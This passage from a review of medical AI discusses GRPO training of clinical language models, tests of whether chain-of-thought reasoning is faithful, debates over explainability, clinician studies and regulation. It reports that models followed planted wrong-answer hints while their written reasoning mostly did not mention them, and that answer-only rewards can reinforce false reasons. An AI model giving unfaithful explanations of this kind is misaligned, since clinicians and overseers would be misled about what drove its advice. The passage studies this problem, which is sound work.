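The last answer has to come from medical knowledge. In the bypass case, the reviewers could reject the simulated blood pressures because they knew how quickly vasopressors act.

None of these methods shows that a recommended treatment works. Lee and colleagues' advice on diuretics, for example, is easy to state, but even a perfect explanation of it wouldn't show whether confounding accounts for the apparent benefit. Clinicians reading the notes might suspect confounding, but confirming it would take a randomized trial of the drug.

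## Can a language model trained on outcomes explain its own advice?

A dosing policy such as the AI Clinician produces only a dose, so researchers have to build an explanation for it afterwards. A language model can write out its reasons before it recommends a treatment, but in tests on medical questions, those reasons often left out something that had changed the answer. Very few of these models have learned from patient outcomes.

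### What the models are rewarded for

In research on language models, an "outcome reward" usually means a reward for the final answer rather than for the steps leading up to it. A model can receive one for answering an exam question correctly, so the reward need not depend on patient recovery.

*Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that several medical projects use closed questions, whose answers a program can check. When a program can't check the answers, developers often use a second language model to grade them. In *CURE-Med* (2026), GPT-4.1 scores each answer from 0 to 1 for how well it matches a reference answer. *Baichuan-M2* (2025) scores answers against a rubric, a list of criteria that includes diagnostic accuracy, suitable treatment and empathy. For *ClinAlign* (2026), doctors corrected rubrics that another model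 had drafted.

These rewards arrive quickly, but they measure agreement with a reference or a grader. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) warns that scoring only the final action can reward a procedure that reaches the right answer but would fail if the case changed.

### How GRPO works

Many of these projects use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematics. The program samples several answers to the same question, scores them, and makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. The size of the change depends on each answer's *advantage*:

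advantage = (answer's reward − group's average reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

Suppose a patient still has low blood pressure after receiving a lot of fluid, and the reference answer is a vasopressor. Suppose also that the model produces four answers and we can see what actually determined each one.

| Recommendation | Reason in the text | What decided it | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
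| Vasopressor | Fluid already given | Fluid already given | 1 | +1 |
| Vasopressor | Fluid already given | A hint in the question | 1 | +1 |
| Fluids | Low urine output | Low urine output | 0 | −1 |
| Fluids | Low urine output | Her age | 0 | −1 |

The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the first two answers get an advantage of +1 and the other two get −1. Training then raises the probability of every word in the first two answers and lowers it for every word in the other two. Designers usually limit the size of each update and penalise the model for drifting far from its starting point.

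If all four answers to a question earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. *ConRub-Med* (2026) handles such ties by having a judge compare the answers in pairs, and counts a preference only if it stays the same when the two answers are swapped.

GRPO is hard to combine with real patient outcomes because it needs a reward for each of the four answers, and a patient's record shows what happened after only one treatment. One of the sepsis language models described earlier trains on simulated patients instead, so its rewards are only as accurate as the simulation.

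### A liver-cancer model rewarded for forecasting survival

In *Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe HCC-STAR, a language model that ranks treatments for liver cancer and predicts how long each patient will live. They started with about 30,000 cases from an American cancer registry, which records facts such as tumour size and months of survival but has no doctors' notes. Another language model expanded these entries into realistic notes. HCC-STAR first learned from worked examples and then trained with GRPO.

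The survival part of the reward measures the accuracy of the forecast. One component is

exp(−|predicted months − actual months| ÷ 12)

If a patient died after 18 months, the model earns 1 point for forecasting 18 months and 0.37 for forecasting 30. It can earn up to 1 more point by correctly predicting whether she would be alive after one, three and five years. It therefore earns as much for correctly forecasting death within six months as for correctly forecasting a long life.

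A separate reward for treatment is highest when the model ranks the treatments that guidelines support first. If guidelines support only one, the model gets 1 point for ranking it first and 0.63 for ranking it second. Cui and colleagues also reward the model for using the right format, being brief, and correctly stating nine facts, including tumour size and cancer stage. They ran separate updates for survival and treatment so that the two goals would not interfere with each other. No part of the reward measures whether a recommended treatment would help a patient live longer.

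After reinforcement learning, the model's survival forecasts ranked patients by risk more accurately than after training on worked examples alone, especially at hospitals outside the training data. Specialists also rated the model's written reasoning as more complete than that of two general-purpose models. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the reward for stating key facts, many of which were on the specialists' checklist. The rating shows that the model learned to mention those facts, but not that they determined its recommendations.

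The main test used past records of 4,190 patients from 12 Chinese hospitals. The model ranked pairs of patients correctly by survival about 74% of the time, compared with 66–68% for standard staging systems. General-purpose models without this training were right 70–73% of the time, so the specialised training improved the forecasts only slightly.

On 60 selected cases, HCC-STAR's first choice agreed with that of a specialist panel 79% of the time. Junior doctors agreed with the panel 63% of the time on their own and 73% when they saw the model's advice. For doctors with five to ten years' experience, agreement fell from 67% to 63% with the advice, and average decision time fell from 59 seconds to 27. All the doctors saw the same cases twice, first without the advice and then with it at least two weeks later, so practice may account for some of the changes.

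The study reports a median survival of 51 months under the model's recommendations, compared with 29 and 32 months under two sets of guidelines. The 51 months is an estimate, because when a patient had not received the recommended treatment, the researchers used the survival time of another patient who had. If the model recommends surgery for a woman whose heart is too weak for it, the calculation may use the survival time of someone fit enough to have had the operation. Cui and colleagues acknowledge this confounding and call the result hypothesis-generating. They checked the model's forecasts against real survival times, but no patient received treatment on its advice.

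### A colon-cancer agent rewarded for matching oncologists

In *Reinforcement Learning in Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning*, Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues (2026) trained a model to gather information before giving advice. The model starts with a one-line summary of the patient and has five turns to request facts from her record, such as a gene test or kidney result, and recommend a first treatment. The records came from 950 patients at the University of California, San Francisco, 142 of whom the team kept for testing.

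GPT-5.2 scored each attempt by comparing it with what the patient's own oncologist had done. It gave 0 to 5 points each for the information gathered, the treatment chosen and the reasoning. The reward was the total divided by 15, minus 0.2 for a formatting error and 0.4 for failing to recommend anything. The patient's condition never changed during an attempt, so the only consequence of a harmful recommendation was a lower score from the judge.

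The team also tried a variant of GRPO called GDPO. GRPO uses only the total score, so an attempt that scores 5 for information and 1 for treatment gets the same advantage as one that scores 1 for information and 5 for treatment. GDPO calculates a separate advantage for each score and then adds them.

| Version | Requests per patient | Treatment score (0–5) | Overall reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 9.0 | 1.88 | 0.34 |
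| GRPO | 4.3 | 3.37 | 0.57 |
| GDPO | 11.2 | 3.45 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.2, for comparison | 38.4 | 2.70 | 0.51 |

Both versions chose treatments closer to the oncologists' after training. The article's abstract also says that training reduced the number of requests, which is true only of the GRPO version. The GDPO version, which scored better, made more requests than the original model.

GPT-5.2 scored the attempts in both training and testing, so part of the gain may come from learning what it scores highly. Four oncologists who tried 34 of the cases under the same rules earned an average reward of 0.57, compared with 0.60 for the GDPO version. The oncologists averaged only 2.9 out of 5 for treatment. If specialists often choose differently from the colleague who treated the patient, the score does not necessarily show whether advice is good or bad.

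The researchers did not measure patient outcomes. Even if independent experts had preferred the model's choices, that would not have shown that patients benefited, because better decisions did not significantly reduce treatment failure in the Kenyan trial.

### Does the written reasoning explain the choice?

The text a model writes before its answer is its *chain of thought*. Researchers call it *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer, which is the same idea as the fidelity of a copied decision tree. A doctor can't judge faithfulness by reading the text, because a false account of how the model reached its answer can still be medically sound.

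One way to test a model's explanation is to change a fact it presents as decisive and see whether the advice changes. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) uses the example of a model that rejects a patient for a clinical trial because the trial takes only patients with stage IV cancer. If researchers change her record to stage IV and nothing else rules her out, the decision should change too. In a similar test, Cui and colleagues changed the transplant criteria in HCC-STAR's instructions, and both its ranking and its stated reasons changed, but a single example can't show how often this happens.

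Another test adds something to the prompt that should not affect the answer and checks whether the model's explanation mentions it. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave three commercial models 100 medical exam questions, then repeated the questions with an added line saying that a particular wrong option was correct.

| Model | Correct without a hint | Chose the wrong option in the hint | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Text mentioned the hint |
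|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 74% | 65 | Almost never |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 86% | 80% | 69 | 51% of the time |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 85% | 74 | Almost never |

A doctor who reads a medical argument for the wrong option would not know that the hint had produced it. In a hospital, the hint might be a colleague's mistaken diagnosis in the notes. Mentioning the hint did not stop Claude from following it. Newer models have replaced these 2025 ones, so current rates may differ.

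*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. An explanation can leave out one influence and still describe others accurately. But when the hint changes the answer, as it usually did here, leaving it out matters a lot to someone deciding whether to follow the advice.

Tests that remove facts are harder to interpret. When Afolabi and colleagues blanked out the part of the question behind each reasoning step, the answer changed only about 10% of the time. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) tested six models on 150 questions. Removing a clinical concept the model had cited changed 23% of answers overall, 21% of correct ones and 40% of wrong ones. They take this as a sign that models reach correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards.

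The percentages could be low even if the models used most of the reasons they cited. If a patient has three signs of pneumonia, removing one should not change the diagnosis, even if the model used all three. An unsure model, on the other hand, may change its answer after any edit, and this test would count the change as evidence of faithfulness. Bolla and colleagues found more changes on hard questions and among models that gave inconsistent answers. In their worked example, two of the concepts counted as real causes, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism, are the model's own conclusions and don't appear in the case summary. The hint results are stronger evidence because the researchers knew what they had added.

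Most of this work examines only the model's inputs and outputs. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review, found no clinical study that compared a model's written reasoning with its internal calculations.

### What happens when only the answer earns a reward

In the GRPO example, the second answer gave a false reason and received the same advantage as the first. The third gave its true reason but became less likely because its recommendation was wrong. Rewarding only the recommendation therefore does not favor truthful reasons. It can even make false reasons more likely, since training reinforces every word of a successful answer.

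*MedAgent-R1* (2026) shows a related problem in a medical model that looks up evidence before answering. Training on answers alone raised its rating for correctness by 0.60 but lowered its rating for factual support by 0.43. The combined rating still rose, from 3.42 to 3.65, which would have hidden the decline. When the researchers replaced the evidence with irrelevant text, this model's accuracy fell by only 5 points, so it had mostly been answering without the evidence it appeared to use. A version also rewarded for faithful reasoning lost 17 points. The larger drop suggests that this version's explanations are more faithful, but it also means that bad evidence would harm its accuracy more.

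Work outside medicine supports the same conclusion. In *GRACE* (2026), rewarding answers alone lowered a small model's faithfulness score from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a reward for each reasoning step that agreed with the source text raised the score to 74.6 and also improved the answers. The extra reward made less difference in the largest model tested, which scored 79.1 with it and 76.1 without it.

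### What rewarding the reasoning can fix

Rewards for reasoning can reduce invented facts and missing steps. For example, HCC-STAR's reward for nine key facts penalises a model that misreads the size of a tumour, and a doctor can check each fact against the notes. But in much of this work, "faithful" means consistent with the patient's record. *MedCEG* (2025) gives its top mark for evidence faithfulness when every step traces back to the case. The second answer in the GRPO example could earn that mark even though a hint decided the recommendation, because the patient had received a lot of fluid.

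Graders can also overrate fluent writing. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) describes a case involving a mild varicocele (swollen veins in the scrotum) in which the reasoning used true facts and sounded sensible but led to advice a doctor considered misdirected. It warns that a language model acting as judge may reward such reasoning. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) rewards the quality of the reasoning whether or not the final answer is correct. If the grader behind such a reward overrates fluent writing, training could make explanations more persuasive without making them more accurate.

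Developers could instead build the changed-fact test into the reward. Each training case would have a second version with the decisive fact altered, and the model would receive the full reward only if its answer and stated reason both changed correctly. This would reward a real link between answer and reason, but only for the kinds of facts that developers thought to alter. An untested influence, such as the order in which the notes list the patient's problems, could still affect the advice without appearing in the stated reason.

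## Must a policy be explained before it is used on patients?

A hospital could reasonably use a policy that nobody can fully explain if trials had shown that it helps patients, but no learned policy for intensive care has passed such a trial. Explanations can't replace that evidence, because in the experiments so far, clinicians liked getting them but they did little to help clinicians recognise bad advice.

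### Should the policy itself be readable?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues against using *black boxes* for decisions with serious consequences. A black box is a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret. She would instead use a model that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules.

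Rudin doesn't think adding a separate explanation solves the problem of a black box. If the explanation always matched the black box, people could use the explanation and discard the original. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong about one recommendation in ten, and a doctor can't tell which one. Anyone looking for a fault then has to check two models instead of one.

A readable model also makes it easier to account for facts missing from the records. COMPAS, a secret scoring system that American courts use to predict reoffending, leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. Judges have to account for that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know they need to. Similarly, a doctor who has just seen a weak heart on an ultrasound scan can't tell how far to adjust a dosing system's recommendation unless she knows whether it already allows for a weak heart.

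Developers often defend black boxes as more accurate. Rudin calls this a myth for data made up of meaningful measurements, as most of the sepsis data are. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a list of three rules based on age, sex and past offences was about as accurate on data from one Florida county. The program that found the list looks for the one with the lowest total of

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

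With λ, the penalty for each added rule, set at 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. When Rudin helped to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, changing the algorithm on a fixed dataset changed performance by at most 1%. The team found faults in the data because they could interpret the results, and correcting those faults made a larger difference.

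She suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law could forbid a black box whenever a readable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would only require organisations to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

Either rule is hard to apply to a treatment policy because old records can't reliably show which policy performs better. When Matsson and colleagues compared readable sepsis policies with black boxes, random treatment scored highest. This uncertainty is a reason to make readable policies the default, because a hospital that accepts a black box gives up the chance to inspect the policy for a benefit nobody has demonstrated.

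Reading a model can also reveal a fault that its score doesn't show. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a pneumonia model with a rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk of death. The model had learned this because doctors sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept more of them alive. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma.

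Doctors could catch that rule because they already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. They have no such shared knowledge of the right vasopressor dose for a particular patient, so a wrong dosing rule could look reasonable to them.

### Medicine uses treatments that nobody can explain

The philosopher Alex John London thinks proof of accuracy matters more than an explanation. According to *“Just” accuracy?* (2022), a reply to him, he reasons that doctors often can't say how or why a treatment works, and that this makes little difference to their practice or to what their patients are entitled to.

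Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone discovered how it works, and researchers still aren't sure how lithium steadies mood. Doctors have also made mistakes by trusting convincing explanations. For decades, surgeons treating breast cancer removed the chest muscles along with the breast because their theory of how cancer spreads implied that taking more tissue would prevent recurrence. Trials eventually showed that smaller operations worked as well. There was also a good explanation for why the drugs in CAST should help, but more patients died on the drugs than on placebo.

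This is a strong argument against demanding an explanation for a treatment backed by trials, but it doesn't support using the AI Clinician or the OVISS policy on patients now, because nobody has run the trials.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, call explanation or testing a false choice, since a hospital can ask for both. They also question the comparison with drugs. Only specialists may operate an X-ray machine, because its users need to know something about how it works and how it can fail, and they think the same reasoning applies to complex AI tools.

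Their most practical point is that developers can use explanation methods to discard an implausible policy before testing it on patients in trials, which are slow, expensive and often unsuccessful. Ji and colleagues found this kind of implausibility when they reviewed individual cases. The rebuilt AI Clinician had predicted that a man dying of lung cancer would survive.

A trial can also miss a harmful recommendation inside a policy that helps on average. Suppose a policy lowers mortality from 20% to 16% for 95% of patients and raises it from 20% to 40% for the other 5%. Overall mortality falls to 17.2%, so the trial looks like a success. Researchers would find the harm only if they thought to examine that 5% separately. Someone who could read the policy might notice that it recommends something odd for those patients. Drug trials have the same weakness, but a drug is one treatment, while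 the AI Clinician's table holds a recommendation for each of 750 patient states.

*“Just” accuracy?* raises a different objection, arguing that fair procedures demand explainability when an AI system allocates scarce medical resources. A patient who is refused a dialysis machine needs to know the reason in order to challenge the decision, and proof that the system is accurate on average doesn't give her one. This objection applies more to systems that allocate beds or machines than to those that choose a dose.

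### False reassurance

In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues criticize the explanations that developers add to a black box afterwards. Such an explanation comes from a second model, which approximates the first and may not show how the first actually reached its output. Doctors may gain what the article calls "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they know how the system works. Babic and colleagues accept readable models and even prefer them for allocating dialysis machines.

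Explaining a policy's recommendations could do harm. Two almost identical patients could get quite different explanations, and a simple, plausible one could make a doctor overconfident. After a mistake, an explanation that only roughly matches the system could mislead investigators. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) warns that current explanation methods can fail for individual patients. It recommends rigorous testing on data from inside and outside the developer's own institution, and advises against making explainability a requirement for clinical use.

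Cinà and colleagues reply that the problem is worst for images. A doctor who sees a kidney highlighted on a scan can't tell what the system recognised there, but if the method highlights a patient's glucose level, she knows what the input means and can object if it shouldn't matter. They add that researchers often misuse p-values, and that the usual remedy is better training, not a ban on significance tests.

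The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Babic and colleagues agree that researchers may find such explanations useful for generating ideas to test or improving a system. The two sides still disagree about whether seeing an explanation helps a doctor make better decisions at the bedside, which experiments can test.

### What clinicians did with the AI Clinician's advice

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, rebuilt the AI Clinician using MIMIC-IV and tried it on 24 intensive-care clinicians. Each one made decisions for four real patients from the records, choosing whether to increase, reduce or leave unchanged the fluids and the vasopressor. The amount of information grew with each patient:

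1. No AI advice.
2. A written recommendation.
3. The recommendation and a chart of the five measurements that did most to determine the patient's state.
4. The recommendation and a chart of five possible treatments, with their estimated values and how often doctors had used each.

The researchers deliberately chose moments when the system disagreed with what doctors had most often done.

Adding the chart of measurements to the written recommendation raised clinicians' rating of the advice's usefulness by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale (interval 0.24 to 1.43). Their rating of how much the advice added to their confidence rose by 1.08 points (0.51 to 1.66).

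The clinicians' decisions hardly changed. They chose the system's treatment about 42% of the time whichever version of the advice they saw, and 33% of the time when they saw none. With 24 decisions for each version, that is a difference of two decisions. They chose the treatment that most senior doctors had chosen unaided 63% of the time without the AI, but only 50% of the time with it. Of the 36 AI-assisted decisions that differed from the senior doctors' choice, however, only six fully matched the system's advice. The advice may have made some clinicians less sure of their own choice without persuading them to follow it, though the study was too small to confirm this.

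Recordings of the clinicians thinking aloud as they worked help to explain these numbers. Seven ignored the advice. Twelve adapted it, for example by giving the recommended fluids but not the vasopressor, or by waiting a couple of hours before starting the drug. Three followed it either completely or not at all, and two always accepted some part of it. Adapting the advice may be sensible, but the policy's estimated score doesn't apply to patients who receive only part of the recommended treatment.

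Another problem was that the chart of measurements showed only why the system had put a patient in one of its 750 states, while doctors wanted to know why patients in that state should get a vasopressor. One clinician couldn't see why a low level of urea in the blood would favour fluids over a vasopressor, and rejected the advice. Eleven wanted information the system didn't have, such as an ultrasound scan or the response to raising the patient's legs.

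*Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026) repeats the common view that a lack of explanations is one of the main barriers to using AI in hospitals. Several clinicians in Sivaraman and colleagues' study, however, said they wanted good evidence that the system improves outcomes.

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), by Myura Nagendran and colleagues, reports a larger experiment in which 86 intensive-care doctors each prescribed two drugs for 16 patients. For each patient, they saw either no advice, doses that other doctors had chosen, an AI's suggestion, or an AI's suggestion with a simple explanation of which inputs mattered. The AI's suggestion strongly influenced their prescriptions, and adding the explanation had no measurable further effect. Doctors who called the explanation useful were no more likely to have been influenced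 by it, so high ratings like those in the smaller study are poor evidence that an explanation works.

### Did explanations help when the advice was wrong?

Neither of those experiments could show whether doctors caught bad advice, because nobody knows the best dose for a given patient with sepsis. Diagnosis is easier to test. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians in the United States descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI advice came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One of these models rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model.

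| Advice | Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0% (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 |

The biased advice did far more harm than the standard advice did good. The heat maps recovered about 2.3 points of the loss (interval −2.7 to 7.2), even though they highlighted parts of the image unrelated to the diagnosis.

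Explanations in words may not help either. Maia Jacobs and colleagues (2021) asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants and compared their choices with those of an expert panel. When a wrong recommendation came with a short, easily understood explanation, clinicians chose less accurately than with no advice. *To explain or not to explain?* (2022), which sets out arguments on both sides, also cites evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise.

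Paul Festor, Nagendran and colleagues tested how doctors responded to safe and unsafe AI advice on sepsis in a hospital simulation suite. Doctors chose a dose, saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation, and could then change their minds. In a 2024 study that tracked the eye movements of 19 doctors, they paid more attention to unsafe recommendations than to safe ones. They paid no more attention to the explanations when the recommendation was unsafe, so they were not using them to work out what was wrong. More encouragingly, the team reported in 2025 that doctors in the simulations rejected about nine in ten unsafe recommendations and about three in ten safe ones.

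The doctors in these simulations had already chosen a dose, so they could compare the advice with their own choice. The unsafe doses were also ones that a specialist should recognise as dangerous. Doctors did worse in a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, in which 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in the use of AI, diagnosed cases with advice from ChatGPT. Those who received deliberate errors in half their cases scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those whose advice had no planted errors.

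A fault such as a misaligned time window would often produce a dose that is somewhat wrong but plausible. None of these experiments tested whether an explanation helps a doctor notice that kind of error.

### What American and European law asks for

In the United States, doctors' ability to check a recommendation can determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a system. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from medical device rules. Among other conditions, the software must advise health professionals rather than patients, and must not analyse medical images or signals. It must also let professionals independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

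The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. In the new version, the agency asks developers to describe the software's logic, the data behind it and its validation results in plain language. The agency also recognises that a clinician making an urgent decision may not have time to review any of this. A system that recommends vasopressor doses for patients in shock would therefore have difficulty qualifying for the exemption. Sivaraman and colleagues took the earlier version of the guidance to mean that the FDA should regulate systems like the AI Clinician as medical devices.

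A system that fails the condition can still be used if the FDA authorises it. Authorisation depends on safety and effectiveness and doesn't require an explainable model, but it doesn't guarantee good evidence from patients. Babic and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that most AI devices had reached the market as substantially equivalent to an existing product, usually without a clinical trial. They wanted the FDA to put more weight on trials for riskier devices and less on explanations.

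If a policy keeps learning, the version the FDA reviewed may not be the one that treats the next patient. The FDA therefore lets developers submit a *predetermined change control plan* with their application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the developer will make and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the developer can make those changes without applying again. For a program like the one in the chronic-pain trial, a plan might allow weekly updates to the rule for choosing session lengths, but not the addition of drug advice.

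The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets duties for *high-risk* systems, which include AI medical devices that need approval from an outside body. Most software that guides treatment is in this group. The developer must make the system transparent enough for a hospital to interpret its output and use it properly. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it. They must also stay alert to *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Qazi's trial suggests that training alone won't keep them alert to it.

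None of this entitles a patient to an explanation of her dose. The Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of some decisions, but only for a separate list of uses, which includes emergency triage and eligibility for public healthcare services but not ordinary treatment advice. This roughly matches the position of Babic and colleagues, who wanted readable models for deciding who gets dialysis but not for every diagnosis or treatment.

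These rules also don't specify how truthful an explanation must be. Rudin pointed out that the EU's data-protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions, left it unclear whether an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. In *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, Babic and Cohen (2023) oppose legally requiring explanations, partly because current methods can't reveal why a system actually produced its output.

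The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the separate list of uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed regulating AI medical devices mainly through medical-device law, which would change how the Act applies to them. Like the FDA, the Act allows a system that keeps learning to change without a new assessment if its developer specified the changes in advance.

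### Checks that don't depend on an explanation

Zhao arranges the evidence for a learned policy in six steps. Each step depends on the ones before it, and a good result at a later step doesn't make up for a failure at an earlier one.

| Step | Question | Possible checks |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the problem given to the system match the clinical decision? | Doctors review the reward, treatments and time steps, and set absolute limits on doses |
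| Identification | Can the records support the comparison? | Look for rare treatments, confounding, missing data and timing errors |
| Estimation | Does the policy seem to improve outcomes? | Use several evaluation methods, report the effective sample size, and compare with simple rules |
| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | Vary the reward, and test on other hospitals, later years and small groups of patients |
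| Prospective study | Does the system help in practice? | Run a silent trial, then limited use, then a controlled trial |
| Lifecycle | Does it go on helping? | Monitor its use, and review or withdraw it if conditions change |

The ladder is a proposal from one review of the field, and nobody has tested whether following it leads to safer systems. It also suits offline policies better than programs like the one for chronic pain, which learned during a trial. But it makes exaggeration harder, because Zhao wants every study to state how far its testing has got. A report on OVISS, for example, would have to state that the system had reached external validation on old records, not use with patients.

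Limits on permitted doses are part of the first step. A hospital might set a maximum rate for norepinephrine, or forbid the system from recommending that the drug be stopped suddenly. Such limits work whether or not anyone understands the policy. But they mainly stop extreme recommendations, which doctors in the sepsis simulations usually caught themselves. A plausible dose that is wrong for the patient would get past both the limit and the doctor.

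The system can also abstain from giving advice when the evidence is weak. Zhao argues that developers should specify how the system will act on an estimate of uncertainty, such as by deferring to a doctor or asking for more information. If the records can't show whether fluids or a vasopressor is better, a system that abstains would not recommend one over the other. Lee and colleagues' diuretic policy deferred to doctors for a similar reason.

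A system that abstains in unusual cases gives no help with the patients whose doctors may most want it. It also abstains only in response to uncertainty that it can measure. If confounding distorts thousands of records in the same direction, the estimate will be wrong but look precise, and the system will still give advice.

In a *silent trial*, the system runs on live hospital data, but the doctors treating the patients don't see its advice. This can reveal practical faults that are hard to see in old records. For example, a laboratory result may be time-stamped when a nurse drew the blood, although the doctors received it an hour later. A policy trained on those records would rely on results before they were available. Specialists can also review the cases in which the system's advice differs most from the doctors' decisions, without any risk to the patients.

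A silent trial can't show whether the advice would help, because every patient still receives the doctors' treatment. Any benefit that researchers calculate from it is another off-policy estimate. To measure the effect on patients, they need a trial in which the advice can change what doctors do.

Such a trial tests the doctors and the system together. Zhao recommends specifying when doctors may override the system and how researchers will analyse those cases. Overrides can also increase the number of patients needed. A trial of the earlier choice between fluids and a vasopressor would need about 900 patients in each group, but about 3,800 in each if doctors followed only half the advice and that halved the benefit. Sivaraman and colleagues describe how clinicians won't follow the advice without a convincing trial, yet the trial can't succeed unless they follow it.

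Randomising individual patients may also blur the comparison, because a doctor who sees the system's advice for one patient may treat the next one differently. Researchers can avoid this by randomising whole units or periods of time, but this usually requires more patients.

After launch, a hospital has to watch for changes in its patients, staff and standards of care. If it tracks only deaths, it will be slow to detect harm. A unit that treats 500 patients with sepsis a year, with a mortality of 20%, expects about 100 deaths. If the system raised mortality to 24%, the unit would expect 120, but chance alone can move the yearly total by about 18 in either direction, so the increase would be only just detectable after a full year.

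Zhao therefore lists other things to monitor, including how often the system recommends each treatment, how often doctors override it, and the quality of the incoming data. A sudden rise in vasopressor recommendations could show up within days. The hospital also needs to decide in advance what would trigger a review or a return to the previous version, and who can order either.

A policy can become harder to monitor once doctors widely adopt it. If nearly every doctor follows the recommended dose, new records will contain few patients who received a different one. The hospital will then have little to compare that dose with, and retraining on those records won't show whether another dose would have been better.
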